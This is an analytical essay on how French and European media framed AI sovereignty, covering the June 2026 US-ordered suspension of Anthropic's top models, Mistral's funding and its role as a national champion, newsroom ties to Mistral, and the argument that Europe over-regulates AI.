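The *place* of the data is the most visible of the four, and governments like to announce data centres. But hosting data in France would not stop the US government from cutting off an American service, although the French AI and Digital Council thinks it might help in negotiations. The economist Julien Pillot told Kulturaustausch that the data centres announced by President Macron would be "crammed full of US technology and operated by American companies".

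*Ownership* concerns the nationalities of the company and its shareholders, which may differ. Control of *chips and models* concerns who can make them, change them and keep them running.

Here is how three imaginary services compare:

| | American model in an American company's data centre near Paris | Mistral model in a French company's data centre | Chinese open-weight model on a German firm's own servers |
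|---|---|---|---|
| Law | European and American | European | European |
| Place of data | France | France | Germany |
| Ownership | American | French, with foreign investors | German operator, Chinese developer |
| Chips and model | American chips; the American company holds the model | American chips; Mistral holds the model | American chips; the German firm has its own copy |
| Could a foreign government stop it overnight? | Yes | Probably not, but Washington could block new chips | Probably not, but new versions might stop coming |

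A vendor could market any of the three as sovereign. The Chinese model is the least patriotic choice, but it is at least as hard to switch off as Mistral's because the German firm has a working copy. It may still carry its developer's censorship. If Ecosia runs its Chinese models on European servers, it may have given up less independence than readers would assume from the headline.

Scholars have found the same confusion in their own field. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews 72 works on AI sovereignty and related subjects. One of them, by Fratini and colleagues, covers 271 articles and finds four models of digital sovereignty, based on rights, markets, centralization and the state. Another, by Edler and colleagues, defines technology sovereignty as keeping the freedom to act while remaining interdependent, a much more modest aim than making everything domestically.

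Tran also judges sovereignty by whether a customer could leave its provider in practice. A public service that wants to change its cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large amounts of data, replace its security systems and retrain its staff. The state keeps full legal authority but may have no workable way to switch. News reports that judge sovereignty by a company's nationality miss this.

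It is also often unclear whose sovereignty is at stake. In Rennolds's round-up, Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, writes about "nations" that need their own models, while Benjamin Haddad, the minister for Europe, writes about what Europe must do. Both could endorse sovereign AI and still disagree about whether the EU or France should control it.

### "Autonomie stratégique" from defence to the news

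The phrase "strategic autonomy" is older than the debate about AI. Răduţ-Gaghi and Tayebi (2025), in *L'autonomie stratégique européenne entre mode discursive et besoin géopolitique*, traced it through official documents and then through the French-language press. The earliest use they found was in the 1994 defence white paper, in which the French government wanted France and Europe to be able to assess conflicts for themselves. EU leaders used the phrase once in their December 2013 conclusions, in a passage about the defence industry.

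The EU adopted strategic autonomy as an aim in its 2016 global strategy without fully defining it, and connected it with energy and cyberspace as well as defence. In 2020 Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, argued that it also covered the economy, technology and health. By June 2024, EU leaders had dropped the phrase from their conclusions and were writing about "strategic sovereignty" and "strategic dependencies" instead.

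Răduţ-Gaghi and Tayebi collected 142 press articles from May 2024 to May 2025 that contained both "autonomie stratégique" and "Europe". They had a language model label every article using a codebook, then compared some of its labels with those of human coders.

- 68 articles (48%) linked strategic autonomy to Donald Trump's return or the American elections, and 20 (14%) to the war in Ukraine.
- 28 articles (20%) were mainly about the economy and technology, a category that includes AI.
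- 115 articles (81%) treated Europe as capable of acting.

The 81% is less impressive than it looks. It includes articles that attacked Europe for doing too little, since they implied that Europe should act. Articles containing "strategic autonomy" and "Europe" are also unlikely to treat Europe as irrelevant.

The codebook also separates an "autonomist" reading, in which Europe is a power in its own right, from a "mercantilist" one, in which it protects its industry and technology. This is close to the difference between autonomy and protectionism. The model was bad at telling such readings apart. It scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for recognising an article's tone. Răduţ-Gaghi and Tayebi suggest that the concept itself is ambiguous, but the model is fairly small and may also have been too weak for the job. A score for agreement between human coders would help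 to decide between these explanations, but they don't report one. They also don't publish how many articles fell under each reading.

Their most useful finding for AI coverage is that the phrase nearly always appeared in reported speech. In *Le Point*, for example, the Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán listed nuclear power, competitiveness and "our strategic autonomy" as points of agreement with Macron. Journalists were mostly repeating politicians' vocabulary, often after a shock from Washington. The same pattern recurred in June 2026, with AI as the subject.

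### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, while its other models kept running. Access returned on 1 July.

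The White House cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its latest models. In *La Maison-Blanche force Anthropic à couper ses derniers modèles aux étrangers*, a brief in the Paris journal *Le Grand Continent*, Storchan (2026) reported that officials had given Anthropic only oral evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

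Reporters could present this as a security scare, a feud or a lesson about dependence. The first French reports were plain. On Saturday morning, the public broadcaster franceinfo published *Anthropic suspend son IA la plus puissante, sous contrainte du gouvernement américain* (2026), with a summary that gave the security reason and did not mention Europe. In Germany, Deutsche Welle's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) described an escalation in Anthropic's "growing showdown" with the Trump administration. The American magazine Fortune (2026) later called foreign customers collateral damage in that dispute.

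By Saturday afternoon, the suspension had entered the French presidential campaign, according to the headline of *Guerre de l'IA", "souveraineté* (2026) on the financial site Boursorama. Gabriel Attal, the centrist candidate, said that the "AI war has already begun", and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, refused to let France become a "digital colony", according to The Edge Singapore. Attal's phrase about war appeared the next day in the Romanian headline of *Războiul AI a început deja* (Coșlea, 2026), a HotNews report on Europe's reactions.

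Rennolds quoted four French politicians, two British and one Dutch. All seven treated the withdrawal as a matter of sovereignty or dependence. In the quoted passages, none mentioned the jailbreak or asked whether the models were dangerous. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that Britain had put "safety not opportunity" first and could not "remain sovereign" if it continued to do so.

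Officials in Brussels and Paris both linked the suspension to Europe's technological independence. The European Commission warned that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and the French edition of Euronews put that warning in its headline, *IA : Bruxelles met en garde Washington sur les restrictions visant Anthropic* (2026). The German technology site The Decoder reports in *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that the Commission's spokesperson also called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needs technological sovereignty. In the headline of RTL's radio item *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026), the French AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, claims that the suspension would allow Europe to "reduce its technological dependencies". A cut-off doesn't reduce dependence by itself, though it may persuade people to pay for alternatives.

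The coverage soon turned to competitiveness too. On 16 June, the summary of franceinfo's *Intelligence artificielle : cinq questions sur le blocage des dernières IA d'Anthropic* (2026) described the consequences as limited but reported worry about the future of the AI race. The next day, Atlantico asked whether Mistral could save Europe. Clubic published *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) ("Europe needs American AI, and that's precisely the problem") on 18 June.

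Clubic reported that Washington had cut off all non-Americans. Franceinfo explained more exactly that Washington wanted to reserve the models for Americans, and Anthropic preferred to shut them down completely. American customers lost access too, so the episode also showed the danger of relying on one company that had fallen out with its own government.

Some French writers challenged the usual remedies while still treating dependence as the problem. Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, argued that Europe has plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacks technological results. Atlantico's *Ne pas fracturer l'IA planétaire ?* (2026) suggested giving up the "lost race" for large consumer models and seeking sovereignty through standards and industrial AI.

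Storchan notes that on 11 June, the day before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for the state to have the power to block models it judged dangerous. An editor worried about extinction risk might have led with that coincidence and asked who should hold such a power, and on what evidence. Storchan did question the evidence, but concluded that France can no longer let technological sovereignty remain a concept. The French AI and Digital Council was openly suspicious of warnings about catastrophic or existential risk, and attributed them to a strategy by large technology companies to keep the most advanced systems to themselves.

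These headlines show which interpretations were available and how quickly they appeared. They are too few to show which was most common.

### The argument for autonomy

The politicians who called June a wake-up call were relying on an argument with four premises:

1. AI will be essential to the economy and the state.
2. Foreign suppliers, or their governments, can withdraw it.
3. Europe can build an adequate substitute.
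4. European ownership gives the public control.

If AI is essential and foreigners can cut off Europe's access to it, dependence is dangerous. But this doesn't show that Europe can end its dependence, or that ordinary Europeans would benefit if it did.

Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet in Rennolds's round-up, but events in June didn't support the comparison. A 19-day power cut would have been a catastrophe, whereas franceinfo described the consequences of losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as limited, and customers still had Anthropic's older models. The French AI and Digital Council concedes in a footnote that the most advanced models do not necessarily raise productivity much yet.

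But Fable 5 was only a few days old, so hardly anyone had had time to build a business on it, and the premise is about what happens once companies have. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen, told the Science Media Center, The Decoder's source, that a cut-off could seriously damage the European economy if its processes can't function without strong AI. Cybersecurity may be the exception, where even a short interruption matters, since a defender who loses the best model may face an attacker who still has one.

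The events of June proved that a government can withdraw a model. The Council lists two earlier cases involving other software: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services under sanctions. It is unclear how often this will happen. The Council considers a large or lasting cut-off of office software or cloud hosting unlikely. For AI, Storchan points out that losing all foreign revenue could make the most advanced models unprofitable, which gives American companies a strong reason to lobby against such orders.

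Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute therefore wants Europe to bargain instead of build, The Decoder reports. He proposes securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic wanted to restore access and was not allowed to. Trade threats are more promising, since they put pressure on the government that gives the order. G7 leaders meeting at Évian that month discussed a "trusted partner" status that would restore access for allies. This might work well in practice, but access would still depend on Washington's permission, so it would not be strategic autonomy.

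The premise that Europe can build an adequate substitute is the weakest of the four. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved public-sector infrastructure off Microsoft, but advanced AI is harder to replace. Röttger doesn't believe Europe can compete with the United States in developing models like Fable 5. Geiping said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks Europe needs several providers of its own because it shouldn't count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

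Other researchers quoted by The Decoder were more hopeful. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing, and Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin also wants Europe to develop and operate its own models. How far they disagree with Röttger depends on what "adequate" means. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argues that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology during a conflict, not making everything oneself. A backup could keep hospitals and tax offices running for 19 days even if it were a year behind the best American model.

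However, someone has to pay for the backup. European cloud services can cost up to 40% more than American ones, according to a Capgemini executive cited in eWeek's *Europe's AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions*. Most customers will use the better or cheaper product until it disappears, so a European supplier that is only needed in emergencies would earn little in normal years. Governments would have to subsidise it or require public bodies to buy from it, and the Council asks for European preference in public procurement. The move from autonomy to protectionism therefore sometimes has a real basis, because autonomy requires some protection if Europe's substitute can't win customers on merit.

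Journalists write least about whether European ownership would give the public control. Bardella called Mistral a "gem" that France should support, but French patients, workers and voters don't get a say in what a company does just because it is French. Mügge, whose work Tran summarises, found that EU discussion of AI sovereignty focuses more on legal independence and competitiveness than on citizens. Relying less on American platforms may strengthen European companies without giving workers or communities more influence.

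The best reply is that dependence makes the law harder to enforce. European rules already apply to American companies that operate in Europe, and Pillot calls regulation "the only lever" for strategic autonomy. But, as Pillot told Kulturaustausch, it is hard to ban Elon Musk's social network X in Europe while Ukraine needs Musk's Starlink satellites. A Europe with its own suppliers could be stricter with foreign ones. It would also have to be strict with its own suppliers, which is difficult for a government that has told voters the country's hopes depend on one company.

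## Mistral and the idea of a national champion

A national champion is a domestic company that the government and press treat as representing the country's interests in an industry. Commercial success isn't enough: L'Oréal leads the world in cosmetics, but ministers don't worry about France depending on foreign cosmetics. A champion also differs from a state company such as the electricity producer EDF, which the government owns and can direct, and from a public research body such as Inria, the national computing institute, which doesn't need customers to survive. Mistral has private shareholders who expect a profit, but French politicians also expect it to protect the country's independence.

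The Paris laboratory Kyutai is harder to classify. The telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google head Eric Schmidt created it in 2023 as a non-profit and promised it €300 million by 2027. It has about thirty researchers and used to resemble Inria more than Mistral, but *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* (Paquette, 2026) reported in September 2026 that it was launching a commercial arm.

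The French state treats Mistral as a champion in several ways:

- **Money.** Bpifrance, the public investment bank, took part in the first funding round.
- **Orders.** The public financial group Caisse des Dépôts announced a partnership with Mistral in May 2026. Its chief executive, Olivier Sichel, said that support for French technology companies had become an essential mission and should come through orders, especially public ones (Caisse des Dépôts (2026)). The group also co-owns Bpifrance, so it is indirectly a shareholder. The defence ministry's AI agency works with Mistral too, according to ActuIA's *Mistral AI*.
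- **Protection.** When the press reported that Apple might buy the company, the far-left deputy Chikirou, in *Préserver Mistral AI*, warned the economy minister that France could lose technological sovereignty.
- **Publicity.** In February 2025 President Macron told television viewers to download Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, instead of ChatGPT.

The economic case for a champion is mostly about scale. Training a leading model costs about the same whether ten companies use it or ten thousand, so one large laboratory may survive where five small ones would fail. Public orders also give a young company some income while its products catch up. But officials may choose badly, as they arguably did under the Plan Calcul, and then find it embarrassing to withdraw their support.

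### From the first funding round to ASML

The argument that Europe was falling behind predates Mistral. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the entrepreneur Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve was telling French scientists and investors that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet. He pitched the idea to Niel in a two-page document, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025). Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral the following spring, and Samuelian-Werve became its strategist.

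Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, before it had released a model. BusinessGhana's *What is Mistral AI* calls this Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding). Reporters had no product to test, so they wrote mostly about the sum and the company's ambition. The law firm Orrick (2026) has advised Mistral from that round to the latest one.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
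|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | about $260 million | Lightspeed (American) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | about $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (American) |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | about $6 billion | General Catalyst (American) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML (Dutch) |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | over €21 billion | Samsung (South Korean), with an American firm and an EU-backed fund |

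No French investor has led a round, although several have joined one.

In February 2024 Microsoft agreed to distribute Mistral's models and invested €15 million. The Associated Press headline *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024) uses the competitiveness frame, because it compares Mistral to its American rival. The article also mentioned Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI, a dependence that Europeans rarely worry about and that a second supplier could reduce. Under the sovereignty frame, the same deal looked like an American giant buying into Europe's alternative, and it was awkward for Mistral, which had just lobbied for lighter rules in the AI Act.

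Mistral's September 2025 funding round was easier to present as a European success. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion. Cafétech's *Mistral, dernier espoir européen dans l'IA* ("Mistral, Europe's last hope in AI") reported that this made ASML the largest shareholder and gave Mistral an answer to critics of its American investors. But the American funds Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed also put in more money, as did the chip designer Nvidia, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025).

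École Polytechnique, the state engineering school where Mensch and Lample studied, called Mistral both a "gem" and a "champion" in *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Cafétech gave a better idea of the company's size. Mistral claimed annualized revenue of €300 million, about ten times its level at the end of 2024, while OpenAI's was $12 billion and Anthropic's $5 billion.

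### €655 million in June 2026

Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million of additional public investment in AI on 16 June 2026, four days after Washington restricted Anthropic's models and a day before VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. The money was for computing power, research and businesses, among other things. Lecornu justified it on grounds of sovereignty, saying France must not depend on the goodwill of partners able to cut off access, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*. The government also promised an AI assistant for about a million state employees.

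Journalists framed the announcement differently:

- The public broadcaster's report, franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026), gave the sum in the headline and described the assistant simply as a conversational AI tool.
- At The Next Web, a technology site that writes in English, Stanciuc (2026), in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*, called it a "sovereign" chatbot, which is the government's own adjective.
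- For Numerama, Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* ("ChatGPT banned for civil servants"), interviewed the minister for public accounts, David Amiel. The site's Facebook teaser said the state was imposing a French model on its staff, and asked whether "technological patriotism" would be enough to guarantee independence from the United States.
- Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard* (2026) called the sum derisory next to the hundreds of billions spent in America, and possibly too late.

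Atlantico harshly criticized France for spending too little and too slowly, which was still an argument about competitiveness. It was right about the amount, since Mistral alone raised more than four times as much from investors twelve weeks later.

The state had already been testing Mistral's models for an assistant of this kind. An agreement published by the ministère de l'Économie (2025) set up a trial until June 2026 on servers certified under SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud services. One of its aims was to document what civil servants needed. The government announced the wider rollout in the month the trial was due to end, so an obvious question for the minister was what the trial had found.

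Mistral benefited from the attention regardless of the plan's merits. Mensch had been in the news on 10 June for accusing American rivals of "fear marketing" (franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026)). A week later, the company was the subject of a viral meme, "Chaton Fat" (fat kitten). Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« On s'est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* ("We found ourselves in the spotlight") that Mensch used the moment to promise a new open-weight model for the summer.

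### The September round and the October model

The technology site Clubic published two articles about Mistral's €3 billion funding round on 8 September 2026. At 9.21, Rochefort (2026) celebrated the "tricolour gem" in *La pépite tricolore Mistral AI boucle la plus grosse levée de fonds*. At 13.27, Boero (2026) was more sceptical in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* ("Is Mistral AI still a French company?"), putting "French champion" in quotation marks and asking who was really paying. Both writers judge the company by its nationality.

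Boero had good reason to ask, because the Korean company Samsung led the round with PSG Equity, an American firm, and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The American investors Advent and BlackRock also joined, as did the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* explains that the European Commission set up the Scaleup fund, worth about €5 billion, so that large European technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad.

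Mealha (2026) wrote in the Euronews article *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* that "Europe's answer to OpenAI" was now considerably better funded. That is true only compared with Mistral's own past, as Landauro and Howcroft gave valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic, nearly 40 times Mistral's, and $852 billion for OpenAI.

Mistral presented its next model, Large 4, on 6 October. Euronews' *Ce qu'il faut savoir sur ML4 de Mistral* (2026) calls it the EU's bet in an open-weight race between the United States and China in its headline, presenting a private company's product launch as a European move. The summary includes the nickname "Le Chonk" and Mistral's claim that the model is the most powerful of its kind outside China.

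FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026), published the next day, gives more of the facts needed to judge that claim. Large 4 has about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 49 billion of them for each piece of text. This saves computation, though the whole model still has to fit in memory. In Mistral's own preliminary results, Large 4 was level with Chinese open-weight models on several tasks and below the best American systems. FrenchWeb concluded that this gave hope of remaining competitive.

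### From OpenAI's rival to a seller of sovereignty

The same FrenchWeb article makes the sharpest comment on Mistral's political role, arguing that Macron made the company a standard-bearer for French innovation and that the role was "oversized" for such a young firm. Critics pointed to the gap between the political language and reality. FrenchWeb says Mistral should earn its status through products, computing capacity and customers. The article criticizes the president more than the company, whose execution it praises.

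The programmers' site Developpez.com gives a less friendly account. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* ("What became of the French start-up Mistral AI?") describes a company that began as a direct competitor of OpenAI, lost ground because it lacked computing power and money, and now specialises in European digital sovereignty. Szczepanski (2026) made a similar argument in May in *Mistral AI*, under the subtitle "Sovereignty as a Business Model". Mistral is less powerful than the industry's leaders, so it sells what they find harder to offer, such as installation on a customer's own premises and control of data.

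Both accounts are plausible, and neither is necessarily an insult. Many banks and ministries can do without the best model but need to know where their files are. But the change creates an awkward incentive, because a company that sells protection against American suppliers gains customers when people fear those suppliers. Its executives therefore have a commercial interest in describing the dependence as dangerous. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, told Landauro and Howcroft that Europe needed its own AI provider because politics can affect access. The events of June support his argument, though Mistral sells the service he was recommending.

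The new strategy is also expensive. Mistral raised $830 million for data centres, according to Startmag's Italian report *Who is fueling the French Mistral to drive AI in Europe?* Cafétech's *Les nouvelles ambitions de Mistral* described three ways to pay for its plans: more funding rounds, a large strategic investor or a stock-market listing. All three would probably bring in more foreign shareholders.

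### American chips and foreign capital

Mistral's nationality matters less for sovereignty than whether foreigners could stop it from serving French customers. The answer is different for foreign investors, chip suppliers and customers.

Foreign capital is the weakest objection. In September, investors paid €3 billion for about 14% of Mistral, valuing it at just over €21 billion including the new money, and Samsung bought only part of that stake. ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% in 2025. Shareholders of that size can't switch off a model. They could press for a sale, but French law allows the government to block a foreign takeover of a company doing AI research.

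Reports about Mistral's owners can also seem to contradict each other. A written question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, says that the company's main investors are non-European, whereas Cafétech says the largest shareholder is Dutch. Both may be right, if the American funds together own more than ASML, the Dutch shareholder. A list of investors isn't enough to show who controls Mistral, which depends on voting rights and board seats.

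The chips are a bigger problem. Nvidia is Mistral's supplier and one of its shareholders. The two companies are planning an AI campus near Paris with Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX, which should eventually draw 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical French nuclear reactor produces (MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI and NVIDIA's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025)). Mistral could survive an overnight cut-off like the one in June 2026, but in an embargo lasting years it would fall further behind with each new generation of chips.

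Mistral may also come to depend on Microsoft for income. Landauro and Howcroft report that in July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Mistral is in a better position than in 2024, since Microsoft now needs something it has. But if computing power ran short, Mistral might have to choose between serving a very large American customer and serving French ones.

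Mistral's best claim to offer independence is its open weights, but Chinese models offer the same protection, and FrenchWeb warns that openness alone no longer sets Mistral apart. The protection also covers only models whose weights Mistral publishes. The French state tested "modèles propriétaires" (proprietary models), so a ministry that built its work around them would still rely on Mistral. According to the written question, the government also hadn't disclosed where its planned assistant, which it calls "sovereign", would be hosted.

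### Who is quoted and what reporters ask

Landauro and Howcroft's report on the September round quotes only Bergqvist. It includes no customer, competitor, independent researcher or critic, and doesn't discuss whether the models are safe or how they might affect jobs. Such omissions are normal in a quick report on a funding round, so they may have nothing to do with Mistral's status as a national champion. The reporters also added facts that Mistral had little reason to advertise, such as how much more its American rivals are worth.

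Outlets differed more clearly in how they handled the company's claim that this was the largest equity fundraising by a European technology firm. Reuters, Euronews and The Next Web attributed it to Mistral, as did LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d'euros pour étendre sa «couche d'IA souveraine»* (2026), with the words "affirme-t-elle" (it claims). Clubic and Baba Aissa in Numerama stated it as fact, but the two sites belong to the same group, so they are weak evidence of a general habit. The claim may well be true, but readers should be told that it comes from Mistral.

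In January 2026 Mensch said that Mistral's revenue should exceed €1 billion that year, according to climateerinvest's *French AI firm Mistral predicts revenue of €1 billion in 2026* (2026), a blog's excerpt from an AFP story in *Le Monde*. In September Bergqvist said the company was on track for $1 billion, or about €860 million, of *annual recurring revenue* by the end of the year. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of sales from continuing contracts projected over twelve months, so a fast-growing company that reaches $1 billion in December has earned much less than that from those contracts during the year. Mistral may have other income, the January report may have confused the two measures, or the company may have lowered its target. Comparing the two figures raises a useful question, but Landauro and Howcroft don't mention the earlier one.

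### News organisations with ties to Mistral

AFP has a direct commercial tie to Mistral. Since January 2025, Le Chat has been able to answer questions using AFP's articles, including an archive of about 38 million texts dating to 1983. Mistral pays for access under a multi-year contract, for an undisclosed price, and may not use the articles to train its models. These details come from AFP's own report, carried by the International Business Times.

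AFP's management used the language of sovereignty more than Mistral did when presenting their deal. Fabrice Fries, AFP's chief executive at the time, told the agency's journalists that the deal would bring "a new revenue stream" and that it joined two organisations with European roots. In its press release, AFP (2025) praised Mistral's openly European identity. Mistral AI's English announcement, *Purr-fectly informed* (2025), doesn't mention European independence and instead promotes accuracy and the number of languages.

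The contract is unlikely to give Mistral much financial power over AFP, which had revenue of €320.1 million in 2023. The French state provided €113.3 million of that to compensate AFP for its public-interest mission. Since the state also invests in Mistral and buys from it, the government may be a more important link between the two than the contract. A 1957 law forbids AFP from letting any outside influence compromise its accuracy or objectivity. The opening of AFP's January 2026 story about Mistral's revenue doesn't mention the contract, though such disclosures often come at the end.

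CMA CGM, Saadé's shipping group, has closer ties to Mistral. It is a shareholder in the company and owns the news channel BFM TV, according to an article reposted by BeBeez. Its other titles include *La Tribune*, *La Provence* and *Corse Matin*, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition regulator. In April 2025 the group also became a major Mistral customer through a five-year, €100 million partnership covering customer service in shipping and fact-checking in its newsrooms (Reuters' *Shipping giant CMA CGM and French AI startup target customer service* (2025)). INfluencia (2025) reported that AI specialists and journalists would work together in a new "AI Media Lab" in Marseille. Mistral AI's *CMA CGM streamlines global maritime operations with Mistral* (2026) still lists fact-checking among the uses. A journalist at BFM TV may therefore report on a company that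 the channel's owner partly owns and that makes the newsroom's fact-checking software.

*Le Monde* has a weaker connection to Mistral through Niel, who invested in Mistral's first round. TheWrap's *Le Monde Acquired by Press Protection Endowment Fund* reported that Niel had transferred his holding in the newspaper to a non-profit fund he had created to protect press independence. *Xavier Niel, le patron de Free, bientôt seul maître à bord* (Musset, October 2026) reported that the fund was about to own all of the company that controls the newspaper. The headline overstates Niel's control by calling him the future "sole master", since the fund has its own board and a body representing staff and readers holds a separate stake. *Le Monde* also has its contract with OpenAI, so it has commercial reasons to favour either company.

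*Le Figaro* has a more distant tie to Mistral. Its owner, the Dassault group, is the main shareholder of Dassault Systèmes, a software company whose subsidiary Outscale provided the servers for the state's trial of Mistral.

The editors of these newsrooms don't appear to have explained publicly how they handle stories about Mistral, and Fries was speaking as a manager. No one seems to have tested whether the ties affect coverage. A researcher could compare BFM TV's and *La Tribune*'s coverage of the September round with that of unconnected outlets, and check which articles declared an interest. Ownership can't fully explain favourable language, because Reuters has no obvious stake in Mistral and still called it "le champion français" in its French report.

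## The claim that Europe regulates too much

In June 2023, the month of their first funding round, Mistral's three founders signed an open letter against part of the AI Act. The German version is titled *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission, des Europäischen Parlaments* (2023). Its signatories argued that European rules are a main cause of Europe's weakness in AI. A popular version of this claim is the saying "America innovates, China copies, Europe regulates."

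### What would have to be true

The saying leaves out most of the argument. The claim holds only if European rules cost developers more than their foreign rivals pay, and if that cost explains Europe's lag better than shortages of capital, computing power and energy do. Anyone who wants looser rules also has to show that loosening them would narrow the gap, and that the economic gain would outweigh the lost protection.

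The European Commission estimates that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), puts the cost at €29,300 per system per year. At that rate, a start-up with three such systems would pay almost €90,000 a year, which is a lot for a company with five employees. Mistral could pay for a year of compliance for 100 systems with a thousandth of the money it raised in September 2026.

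American companies have to follow the same rules when they sell in Europe. But a European start-up usually sells at home first, so it has to comply from its first customer, while an American one can grow in the United States before hiring European lawyers. The cost argument is therefore plausible for small companies with high-risk products, but much weaker for large developers.

The AI Act is also too recent to have caused most of the lag. Europe already had no equivalent of ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years before the Act's first provisions took effect in February 2025. Older laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may have done some harm, and so may the expectation of new ones. Britain is a partial test, because it stayed outside the AI Act but kept most of the GDPR. It has no domestically owned rival to OpenAI either.

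Cédric O, one of the letter's organisers, was France's digital minister until May 2022 and then co-founded Mistral. He now considers money the first problem for European sovereignty, as he told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 13 May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He said that AI companies need money, talent and a market, and that Europe has the talent. He called building data centres, which depends on electricity, the first obstacle to AI. In a hearing record from Ville de Paris (2025), a company that builds AI models likewise describes computing power as hard to get and extremely expensive.

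O also said that fifteen or twenty years ago American venture capital investment was about fifteen times Europe's, and that by 2022 it was three times Europe's, though he feared that AI had widened the gap again. If he is right, Europe was catching up in the years when it introduced the GDPR. O has founded two AI companies, so he has an interest in getting investors to fund such companies, but he had a similar interest in 2023, when he was blaming the rules.

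Capital and regulation aren't entirely separate causes, since investors may avoid a country because of its laws. The letter's signatories predicted that they would. Yet Mistral closed its first two funding rounds in June and December 2023, while the law was still under negotiation. So the threat of regulation did not scare investors away from Europe's most promising developer, but the rounds don't show whether it discouraged people from founding other start-ups.

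Looser rules would also help American companies in Europe, so they would help European companies catch up only if the current rules burden them more. Some compliance work would also shift to other companies. If a model's developer doesn't have to test or document it, the hospital supplier or carmaker that builds on the model has to do more of that work. Companies also value predictable rules. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner then responsible for the AI Act, argued in *Artificial intelligence* (Breton, 2023) that regulation gives start-ups the legal certainty they need. In the same statement he rejected pressing "the pause button", apparently a reference to the call that spring for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models.

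The value of the lost protection is the hardest part to judge, because different people bear the costs and receive the benefits. An employer saves money if nobody has to check its hiring software for bias, while the applicants whom the software wrongly rejects are harmed, usually without knowing it. Even a small reduction in extinction risk would be worth far more than the compliance costs quoted above, but it is hard to show that a particular rule achieves one.

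### The executives' letter of June 2023

More than 150 people signed the letter, including the heads of Siemens and Renault. O organised it with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. The signatories objected to the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament had adopted on 14 June. That version placed duties on foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, regardless of how they were used. O told Reuters that Parliament had moved from regulating risks to regulating a technology.

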